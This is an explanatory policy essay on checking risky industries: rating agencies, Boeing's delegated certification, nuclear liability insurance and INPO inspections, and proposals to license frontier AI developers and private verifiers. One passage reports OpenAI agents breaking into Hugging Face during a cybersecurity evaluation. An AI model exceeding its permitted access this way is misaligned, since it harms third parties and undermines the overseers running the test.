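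The agencies eventually paid for their mistakes. Standard & Poor's settled American government claims over its ratings for $1.375 billion in 2015, and Moody's settled for $864 million in 2017. These penalties came about a decade after the ratings, too late to influence the analysts who issued them.

### Boeing's own certifiers

Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, false readings from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had approved the design. Under a long-standing system of delegation, Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf had been responsible for much of the certification work.

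In September 2020, the House Transportation Committee's final report on the Boeing 737 MAX found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, including the result of a simulator test of MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Designers were allowed to assume that pilots would react within about four seconds. The committee also found that, in some cases, Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of a safety concern and did not pass it on. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

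Concealment by these employees was only part of the failure. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful after its early safety assessments. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers at the agency said they did not. An international panel of aviation regulators had found in 2019 that the FAA received information about MCAS in fragments, which made it hard for anyone there to see the whole danger.

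An advisory committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary defended the FAA's delegation of certification work to manufacturers' employees in January 2020. The FAA could not easily hire enough engineers to replace these experts, and American airlines had achieved an excellent safety record under the same system. Congress kept delegation, but a law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each employee a manufacturer selects for the work and sets penalties for managers who interfere with it.

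### Who chooses, pays and re-checks

Independence and re-checking work best together. Duflo and colleagues argue that if plants could still pick their auditors, re-checks alone would do little, because auditors known to be lenient would still attract clients. If a regulator assigned auditors but nobody re-checked their work, a plant could bribe the assigned auditor. Low fees would undermine both measures, because auditors who can't afford to take measurements have to make them up. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, because auditors could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the plant.

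Auditors' concern for their reputations is a weaker safeguard than theory suggests. The theory is that a large firm with many clients will not risk its name for any one of them, so a market with a few big auditors should be more honest than one with many small ones. Three agencies dominated credit rating, but their reputations did not prevent the failures of 2006. A rater that is too generous wins business this year, but the damage to its name may come years later and hurt its competitors too.

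The checker therefore needs to lose something soon after a false report. In Gujarat, an assigned auditor who reported inaccurately could lose a third of the top fee within the year. An insurer that employs its own inspectors, as boiler insurers do, pays the claim if they miss a fault. By contrast, a Boeing employee who raised a concern might annoy the people who decided their pay and promotion, and would probably face no consequences for keeping quiet.

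Random assignment is harder when an auditor must spend months learning how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial auditors, for example, might need assignments longer than a year. The public or an industry fund could still pay them, and an outside body could choose them. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States considered a milder change, which was to make companies switch auditors periodically. Three former heads of its stock-market regulator supported the idea, but Congress did not adopt it.

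Re-checking also requires something that can be measured again. A second team can take much the same kind of reading from a chimney ten days later. Nobody could verify the rating on a new mortgage security so directly, because its accuracy depended on whether thousands of households would repay over many years. A second team can repeat the tests on an aircraft or an AI model, but only if it has the same access and expertise as the first. It also has to know which tests to run, and the FAA engineers who had not heard about the stronger version of MCAS had no reason to ask for new tests.

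## How has nuclear power been insured against catastrophe?

American nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect the plants they cover, and pay claims if those engineers miss a fault. Researchers who want insurers to supervise frontier AI developers therefore often start with nuclear power. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of frontier AI, calls nuclear power the most direct parallel among the industries it examined.

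Reactors were hard to insure in the 1950s because insurers had few customers, no past claims, and a severe tail risk, meaning a very unlikely but extremely large loss. Insurers of frontier AI would have much the same difficulties, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models and there is no record of catastrophic losses from AI. But as Reddy points out in a short essay, reactor designs were fairly stable, and it is easy to trace how a reactor failure causes harm. AI systems change quickly, and a model may contribute to harm through several intermediate steps.

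### Who pays after a reactor accident

Electricity companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. A 2021 report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, describes how the law has changed (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, *The Price-Anderson Act*). At first, insurers could offer $60 million of cover. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the law capped total liability for an accident at the combined $560 million.

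In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's promise with one from the industry. If an accident cost more than the insurers' layer covered, the owner of every large reactor would have to pay a share of the rest. This second layer grew with each new reactor. In November 1982, when the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor, the two private layers together passed $560 million, and the government's promise effectively lapsed for large reactors.

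The amounts are now much larger. Suppose an accident at one plant does $20 billion of damage to the public. Under the rules in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the money would come from these sources:

| Source | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's own liability policy | $500 million per site | $0.5 billion |
| Owners of all reactors in the scheme | 95 × $158 million | $15.0 billion |
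| A 5 per cent surcharge on those owners | 95 × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | about $16.3 billion |

The 95 reactors are the 94 in operation and a retired one in California that still takes part. The surcharge applies only if a court finds that claims may exceed the first two amounts, which total $15.5 billion. In this example, $3.7 billion of damage remains, and nobody in the industry has to pay it. Congress has committed to considering further relief, but the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

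American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that share the risk, sells all the liability policies. The average site paid about $1.5 million in premiums in 2025. Across 54 sites, that is roughly $80 million a year, so a single full payout of $500 million would use up about six years of premiums. That amount is also the most the pool will pay over a site's lifetime. According to Trout, the pool's maximum cover has not grown substantially since 1957 after adjusting for inflation.

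Reactor owners pay for the second layer gradually, and only after an accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for Congress, puts the limit at $24.7 million per reactor per year. At that rate, collecting the full $15 billion would take more than six years. The limit protects the owners' finances but could delay compensation to victims.

The Act also channels liability to the plant's owner. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must give up most legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness or work out whether the owner or a supplier was at fault. Channelling also lets insurers commit more money to a single policy, because one accident can't produce claims under many suppliers' policies. Ordinary property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents, so a family living near a plant could not claim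 on its home insurance.

Investors still worry about who would be liable for an accident. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Japanese lenders were hesitating over a $40 billion plan for small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama because they feared having to pay for a meltdown. According to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), an excerpt from that report, American officials had promised that the lenders would bear no liability, but had not put the promise in legal terms.

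The government would also resume its old role for some new designs. The owner of a reactor of less than 100 megawatts needs no more than $74 million of insurance and is exempt from the second layer, and the government covers further damage up to the original $560 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) lists several planned reactors below that size, including an 80-megawatt design for a site in Texas.

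European countries rely more on public money. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) puts the minimum cover under the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability, at €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together. The total of €1.5 billion is about a tenth of the American figure.

### Why owners watch one another

If a reactor causes a $16 billion accident, its owner pays the same share of the second layer as the owner of any other reactor, however well run. Each owner therefore has a reason to supervise the others. But sharing the bill also makes supervision more necessary, because an owner that makes an accident at its own reactor less likely gets only about 1 per cent of what the industry saves on the second layer.

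The risk of losing the reactor gives its owner a stronger motive to prevent accidents than liability does. In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The liability insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while cleaning up the plant cost about $973 million and took 12 years. The NRC responded by requiring every site to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for its own clean-up. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the electricity companies, sells this cover.

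That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its plants. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, argues that the accident made owners realise they were one another's insurers. This can only be part of the explanation, because the sums were small at the time. The insurers' layer was $160 million in 1979. If it was still that size in 1982, when 80 reactors brought the total to $560 million, owners were liable for about $5 million per reactor. The claims from Three Mile Island stayed within the insurers' layer, so the other owners paid nothing. They had more to fear from lost public trust and tougher regulation, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident had just told the industry to police itself.

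*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the official 2011 report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO worked at that time. A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years, spending two weeks there and several more on preparation and review. Some were permanent INPO staff, and the rest came on loan from other electricity companies. They watched crews handle simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, training and management.

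INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the companies' chief executives and read out every site's grade. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it at the meeting, and a plant that got a 5 had to shut down. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1, and no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

The grades also affected the cost of insurance. NEIL could look at them, though not keep copies, and it charged highly rated sites less. It required its customers either to belong to INPO or to show that they had equivalent oversight, and no company had ever left INPO. The threat of losing cover probably matters more than the discount. The NRC requires clean-up insurance and only NEIL sells it, so a plant that NEIL dropped would violate federal rules. Although INPO is nominally voluntary, much of its power therefore comes from the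 NRC's insurance requirement.

INPO's best-known success took years and required help from the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In December 1984 INPO inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where workers were sleeping on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and sharper letters, and the NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner proposed a recovery plan, an industry panel assembled by INPO condemned the plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

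INPO avoids one fault of the old audit system in Gujarat, because no plant chooses or pays its own inspector. It also matches industry salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect. But the plants still fund it collectively, and outsiders don't see the grades. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has at times criticised INPO and the NRC for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether industry funding compromises INPO's impartiality.

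### Did insurance make the plants safer?

American plants improved a great deal after Three Mile Island, according to figures INPO gave about 28 years later in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. In the early 1980s, a typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year and produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have generated at full power. By the time of the report, most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year, and median output was above 91 per cent. Workers' collective radiation dose and the industrial accident rate had both fallen to about a seventh of their 1980s levels.

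The improvement can't all be credited to insurance. Every plant had an NRC licence, federal inspections, compulsory insurance and INPO membership, so there is no group of uninsured plants to compare them with. The NRC also imposed new rules after Three Mile Island and again after the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan. Owners also had a commercial reason to improve, because a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly stops earning money. These figures mostly measure everyday reliability, which may be a poor guide to the chance of a meltdown.

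There is better evidence that the insurers understood the risk. American Nuclear Insurers inspects sites and adds surcharges for weaker ones, and Trout reports that the insurer's ratings correlate with the NRC's findings and with INPO's private safety index. In 1981 researchers calculated from premiums that insurers were assuming about one serious core accident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government-commissioned study had estimated one in every 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers' estimate was closer. Insurers charge extra when they are unsure, which may explain some of their pessimism, but they did not simply accept the official estimate.

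The regulator's role is changing. In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping its rule that plants keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and relying on fixed limits instead. Critics in Congress say the Trump administration has weakened the agency's independence, partly by dismissing a commissioner without cause. Supporters say the administration is removing unnecessary obstacles to building reactors. Insurers and INPO could maintain standards if federal rules loosen, but serious accidents are so rare that several years without one would be little evidence that they had done so.

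### Is the liability cap a subsidy?

Critics of Price-Anderson say that its liability cap lets the industry avoid part of the cost of its risks. For an American accident similar to Fukushima, involving three reactors at one site, the cap would be $47.8 billion. Media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service put Fukushima's damage to the public at more than $90 billion, and Arceneaux and colleagues put the accident's damages at more than $200 billion.

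The yearly value of the subsidy depends mainly on how likely such an accident is. Suppose one in ten serious core accidents did $200 billion of damage (an invented proportion). A cap of $16.3 billion would leave about $184 billion uncovered. At the old official accident rate of one in 20,000, the expected uncovered damage is about $0.9 million per reactor per year, slightly less than the $1.1 million that a single-reactor site pays for its liability policy. At the insurers' old rate of one in 400, it is $46 million. Plants have improved since then, so $46 million is probably too high today, but the range shows why people who disagree about reactor safety also disagree about the subsidy.

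Supporters reply that the Act guarantees victims money they might not otherwise get. At Three Mile Island, insurers had cover available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families, and later repaid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Other claims took much longer, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. Arceneaux and colleagues describe the Act's cost to the public as negligible, because private cover has replaced the government's promise for large reactors. No accident has used up even the first layer of cover, but the same record would be expected for most of the life of a scheme that greatly underpriced a very rare disaster.

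The cap could also make owners less careful. Trout (2024), who proposes a similar system for AI developers in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that liability is already limited in practice for a company that cannot pay its full damages. A cap well above the company's assets, with compulsory insurance up to the cap, can put more money at stake than unlimited liability with no insurance.

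This is a good defence of caps in general but a weaker one of the nuclear cap. Trout suggests that raising a cap far beyond about $200 billion would do little to make companies more careful, but the nuclear cap is a twelfth of that. An owner's share of the second layer is at most $166 million per reactor, and a large electricity company could pay many times that, so the cap does reduce the amount such a company has at stake. The prospect of losing the reactor partly makes up for this, but it gives the owner no reason to spend more on protecting the public than on protecting the plant.

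### Sharing terrorism losses with the government

The American government still shares the cost of terrorism claims with insurers. Before September 11, 2001, insurers usually included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they quickly excluded terrorism or charged far more for it. The price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government pays part of insurers' losses above a threshold.

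Insurers keep some of the terrorism risk, so they have a reason to estimate it. Companies now sell models of this risk, which, according to Trout, underwriters regard as very uncertain but better than nothing. But the owner of an office tower can do little to prevent a terrorist attack. Reactor owners share the bill for one another's accidents and know how to run a plant safely, so they have both the motive and the knowledge to supervise one another. The government's share of terrorism risk keeps insurance available but doesn't create a similar group among the insured businesses.

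## Should frontier AI developers need a licence?

An American nuclear plant needs a federal licence and insurance, but no federal statute requires a frontier AI developer to have either. In practice, the Trump administration has decided since June 2026 when some of the most capable models could be released to the public. In early December, members of Congress put forward two proposals to give the government that power by law.

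### Engineers, companies, training runs, releases and uses

Occupational licences go to individuals, so the closest equivalent for AI would be a licence for the engineers who train models. Lawmakers and programmers have shown little interest in this. NCEES, the American council that examines professional engineers, dropped its software examination in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it in five sittings. An engineer can sign the drawings for a bridge and answer for them personally, but hundreds of people work on a frontier model, and the executives who decide when to release it may not be engineers.

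A licence could instead go to the company, as a banking licence does. The regulator would judge how well the company protects its models from theft, who inside it can stop a release and whether it reports accidents. Such a licence mainly addresses hidden conduct, and a company that lost it would lose its whole business. A licence for a training run would require a company to get permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. It could stop a dangerous model from being built, but the regulator would have no model to test, and even the developer can't be sure what the model will be able to do.

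Licensing a model's release is more like approving a new medicine, because the regulator can test the finished product. But a release licence does not cover what happens during a company's own tests, when models can already do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an investigation that the independent evaluator METR published in August.

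Regulators can also license a specific use of a model. Utah did something like this in January 2026, when it let the company Doctronic use an AI system to renew prescriptions, which is normally done by doctors and other licensed professionals. The programme covered about 190 common medicines and excluded pain and ADHD drugs. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could act alone, and Doctronic bought malpractice insurance for it.

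Utah could compare this system with doctors doing similar work. Doctronic reported that its treatment plans matched clinicians' plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases, although urgent care differs from renewing prescriptions. A general-purpose model cannot be compared with any one profession in this way, because it may write software, answer medical questions and look for security flaws.

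### Proposals since 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that licensed AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for regulating risky uses of AI instead.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that waiting for harm and then suing is a poor defence against dangerous AI models. A model can develop dangerous abilities that its developer didn't expect, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and the abilities can spread quickly if someone steals or copies the model. The group, which included employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed that governments set safety standards, make frontier developers register and report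 on their work, and enforce the standards, possibly by licensing both the development and the deployment of frontier models. They acknowledged that licensing could slow innovation and that companies might capture the regulator, and they wanted to exempt most AI systems.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for a licensing law. It would have required companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to register with an independent oversight body, test their models before release, report incidents and accept audits. Congress did not enact it. In 2025 the two senators instead proposed a bill requiring developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal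 oversight into frontier AI*. The bill would cover open-source models and fine violators at least $1 million a day.

Altman had moved the other way by May 2025, when he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for regulation falls between his two positions. It would require a federal evaluation before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, pointed out that the evaluator could not block the model and that the developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed a deadline.

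Many of these proposals choose which models to regulate by the computing power used to train them. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued against this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Developers had begun to get better results by giving models more computing time to answer, so training compute had become a worse guide to what a model can do. Some dangers, such as weak security or the use of unreleased models to automate AI research, are also not tied to a single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the conduct of companies instead, selected, for example, by their yearly spending on AI research and development.

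A spending test exempts most start-ups, and developers can't easily evade it by splitting up a training run. It would also exempt a small company that cheaply modifies a powerful model someone else has published, so a second test based on what a model can do is probably needed.

Governments can regulate AI developers without licensing them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that state measures in California, New York and elsewhere share a focus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. Under these rules, developers disclose their plans but don't have to wait for permission. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would add a federal register of large developers, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office.

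### China's registration rule

China has required something close to a licence since August 15, 2023. Under its interim measures on generative AI, a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. This covers practically any public chatbot. The filing is formally just a record, but the company can't properly launch the service until the regulator accepts it. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. The measures exempt research and internal business tools, so a company can train a model without this approval.

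A technical standard from 2024 sets the requirements for passing and lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Reviewers check the model's answers to a sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer.

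China's experience shows that a government can run a permission system for hundreds of AI services once it has decided what counts as a pass. It is much weaker evidence that licensing prevents catastrophes, because the pass criteria concern what a chatbot will talk about, and a model could meet them and still be very good at breaking into computers.

### How American developers came to wait for approval

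The American system began with Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, whose hacking abilities alarmed the government. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed agencies to protect federal systems from AI-enabled threats and to work with companies on security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order also called for a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models. Under one clause, nothing in the section on that framework authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

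What happened next is set out in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by a think tank that opposes the administration:

- On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from public use.
- On June 26 OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were.
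- On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch.
- In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it.

Export controls normally restrict what leaves the country, but American law can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. The operator of a public chatbot can't easily check its users' nationality, which is probably why an export rule closed a service to Americans. The withdrawal was temporary, and Anthropic had a newer version of Fable on the market by November, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis compared the leading models.

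No law obliged OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress argues that the company complied because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. That is an inference about motive, but Altman publicly called the limited launch bad news and described working with the government towards a general release. Whatever its motive, OpenAI delayed the general release until officials agreed. The think tank also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

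Critics object most to the secrecy. In August, senators asked the administration which legal powers it was using and which officials decided on releases (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the undisclosed framework (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages, but according to Marcus (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026), the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". In October, Conner (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026) wrote that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two assessments are not independent.

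If officials published their exact hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them. That justifies withholding the test questions, but not the list of covered models or the name of the office that decides. An electrician who fails a licensing examination knows who set it and what it covered.

The administration has kept adding requirements. Its AI task force, the SI Force, told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, Transformer newsletter, 2026).

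### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft

Some members of Congress want a statute to replace this improvised system. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut those systems down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*). A kill switch helps after something has gone wrong and doesn't require developers to get permission beforehand. By September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In a letter that month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other organisations urged the Senate to have the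 government, not the companies, set binding standards and to leave states free to go further.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. The checking would be done by independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies licensed by the government. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

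The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only current frontier AI bill with support from both parties. Its sponsors are the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models harmed third parties through actions nobody intended. The sponsors' outline added civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

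The two proposals have different defaults. Under the MONITOR Act, a model stays off the market until someone approves it, so a slow regulator costs the developer money. The SAFE AI draft would mainly give the government power to block models, which means a dangerous one may be released if the regulator is slow. The Institute for Security and Technology made a similar criticism of OpenAI's blueprint. It thought the blueprint would bind developers only to the extent that the federal evaluator had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

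The SAFE AI draft goes further than a release licence. It would let the federal evaluation centre require companies to set limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, or on the resources they put into development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues, who favour strong regulation, think this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. They call the draft the strongest of the current proposals.

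The proposal's main weakness is its timing. The Commerce Secretary would get the power to halt models in an emergency almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could stop a model without most of the standards and evaluators meant to inform that decision. This would resemble the present arrangement, but with a firmer legal basis.

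Neither proposal would override stronger state laws. Neither is close to passing, and the SAFE AI draft has one Republican sponsor.

### Deciding without an agreed test of safety

Frontier AI has no safety rule as well established as hand-washing was for midwives. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argued for licensing private verifiers instead of paying the government to run safety tests, on the grounds that "the tests don't exist yet". Basic terms can also take years to define. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report.

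An imperfect test can still be worth using. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of 1,000 models submitted for approval are dangerous, and that the test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 per cent of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous models | Safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Fail the test | 16 | 98 |
| Pass the test | 4 | 882 |

Of the 114 models that fail, 98 (86 per cent) are safe, and their developers will have good reason to complain. The other 16 are dangerous, so the test is still worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than about six times as much harm as holding back a safe one (98 divided by 16). If only 2 models in 1,000 are dangerous, the harm has to be about 62 times as great. People who disagree about licensing often disagree about how common dangerous models are and how bad the worst would be, and a better test would not settle either question.

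The four dangerous models that pass pose a separate problem, because official approval may make customers less careful with them. A regulator can reduce the risk by approving a model for a limited group first and widening access as evidence comes in. The staged release of GPT-5.6 followed this approach, though the government did not say publicly what it learned from the first stage.

The lack of a good test of model safety is a stronger argument against licensing models than against licensing companies. A regulator doesn't need a theory of AI safety to check whether a developer reports incidents, guards its models against theft or gives outside testers the access it promised. These checks would make it harder for a company to hide evidence that a model is unsafe, although they wouldn't show that a model is safe. The evidence could also help improve the test.

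### Whether officials can keep up

In *Check Before Launch*, Third Way, a centrist think tank that favours compulsory checks, says the Commerce Department's evaluation centre has a budget of $15 million, too little to assess models systematically. The government also has to compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world. The same difficulty helps explain why the Federal Aviation Administration left so much certification work to Boeing's employees.

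Funding is the easier part to fix. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, and an AI regulator could do the same. With 10 covered developers, a fee of $15 million each would multiply the centre's budget by ten. The developers would have no say over who examined them, which would avoid the fault in Gujarat's old audit system, where companies chose their own auditors.

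The SAFE AI draft would place evaluators inside companies, where they could see how engineers build and test a model without relying on what the company chose to send them. Evaluators who share an office with the staff they inspect may also adopt their views, or hope to work for the company later. Government evaluators would be free of the pressure that Boeing's in-house certifiers reported, but Congress would still have to limit how soon they could take jobs with the developers.

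### Large companies and the cost of compliance

Friedman complained that established practitioners use licensing to keep out newcomers, and Altman's 2023 call for licensing invited the same suspicion. A licence that cost $20 million to obtain would take up 0.2 per cent of a $10 billion yearly budget, but 20 per cent of a $100 million one.

Exempting companies below a spending threshold, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would allow, removes most of this burden, but it doesn't help a company trying to grow past the threshold. Approving each release also limits the grandfathering that protects existing members of many occupations, because an established developer's next model has to pass the same test as a newcomer's. The remaining barrier may be modest next to the cost of training a frontier model, though a long review would hurt a company with one product more than a company with twenty.

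Recent lobbying suggests that developers may want a weak standard more than a high barrier. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Altman's opposition to government approval in 2025 suggests the same preference. A frontier developer has more reason than a dentist to want an easy test, because it has to submit every new product, while a dentist passes the examination once and then gains if it keeps others out.

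### Open-weight and foreign models

A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June, but it can't recall a model's weights (the numbers anyone needs to run a copy) once it has published them. Revoking a licence afterwards would achieve little, so for these models the decision before release matters most. This is a reason to include open-weight models, as Blumenthal and Hawley did in 2025. But some licence conditions would effectively ban them. For example, a developer can't monitor how people use a model they have downloaded, so a licence that required continuous monitoring would rule out publishing the weights.

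A licence requirement is harder to enforce against foreign developers. The United States can stop a Chinese company from selling a service to Americans, but it can't make the company seek permission before publishing model weights from Beijing. The Center for American Progress names DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the Chinese companies developing frontier models, but judges that the leading American laboratories are clearly ahead.

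The size of that lead determines how much a licence can achieve. Suppose American developers are six months ahead. A one-month review leaves them five months ahead, but an eight-month review lets an unexamined foreign model arrive first. If the review finds a danger and the government blocks the model, Americans gain at most six months before a similar one appears abroad. That time could be valuable if software companies use it to fix the flaws such a model would find. Without such preparation, or a similar rule in China, the block only postpones the danger. This is a reason for short reviews with firm deadlines, although a deadline also lets a model through when an underfunded regulator runs out of time.

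### Political control of releases

Officials who can block a model can also use that power to favour their friends. The Center for American Progress says that, under secret criteria, the administration could give the Republican National Committee early access before an election as a "trusted partner" and deny that status to its Democratic counterpart. The administration could also hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which the president's family had invested. The think tank adds that officials might secretly demand changes to a model's answers about politics as a condition of release, as China does openly under its registration rule.

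No one has shown that the administration has committed any of these abuses. But it was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it imposed the export controls. The Defense Department had been fighting since February to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Outsiders cannot tell whether the government acted on June 12 because of the danger or because of the dispute, and even an honest official could not prove which it was.

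Supporters of a statute can reply that the government is already involved in release decisions without one. Congress could require published criteria, written reasons and a right to challenge a refusal in court, none of which developers can count on now. The Center for American Progress distrusts this administration but still wants Congress to consider giving presidents a clear, temporary power to restrict models, subject to such limits. Court review may be the least useful of these limits, because a frontier model can be out of date within months and a developer that wins its case after a year gains little. Published criteria and prompt written reasons would work sooner, since competitors and journalists could compare how the government had treated similar models.

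Who makes the decision also matters. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's centre, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is meant to be independent. An agency led by several commissioners with fixed terms would be better protected, but perhaps not by much, since the administration has already dismissed a nuclear commissioner. The SAFE AI draft gives the power to block a model to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss at any time.

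## Could licensed private verifiers check AI developers?

The Commerce Department's evaluation centre has too few staff to assess every frontier model, and the White House can pressure it. The MONITOR Act and several other proposals would leave most of the checking to licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs). Supporters expect IVOs to know more about AI than officials do and to improve their methods as they compete. Competition could also make them lenient if developers choose and pay them.

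### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that legislators know too little about AI to write detailed rules for it, while companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public. They proposed a market in which the government decides what outcome it wants and private regulators work out how to achieve it. A private regulator earns a licence by showing that its methods should work. Every company the law covers must hire one, but can switch to a rival that does the job more cheaply or with less disruption. The government checks the results and can revoke licences.

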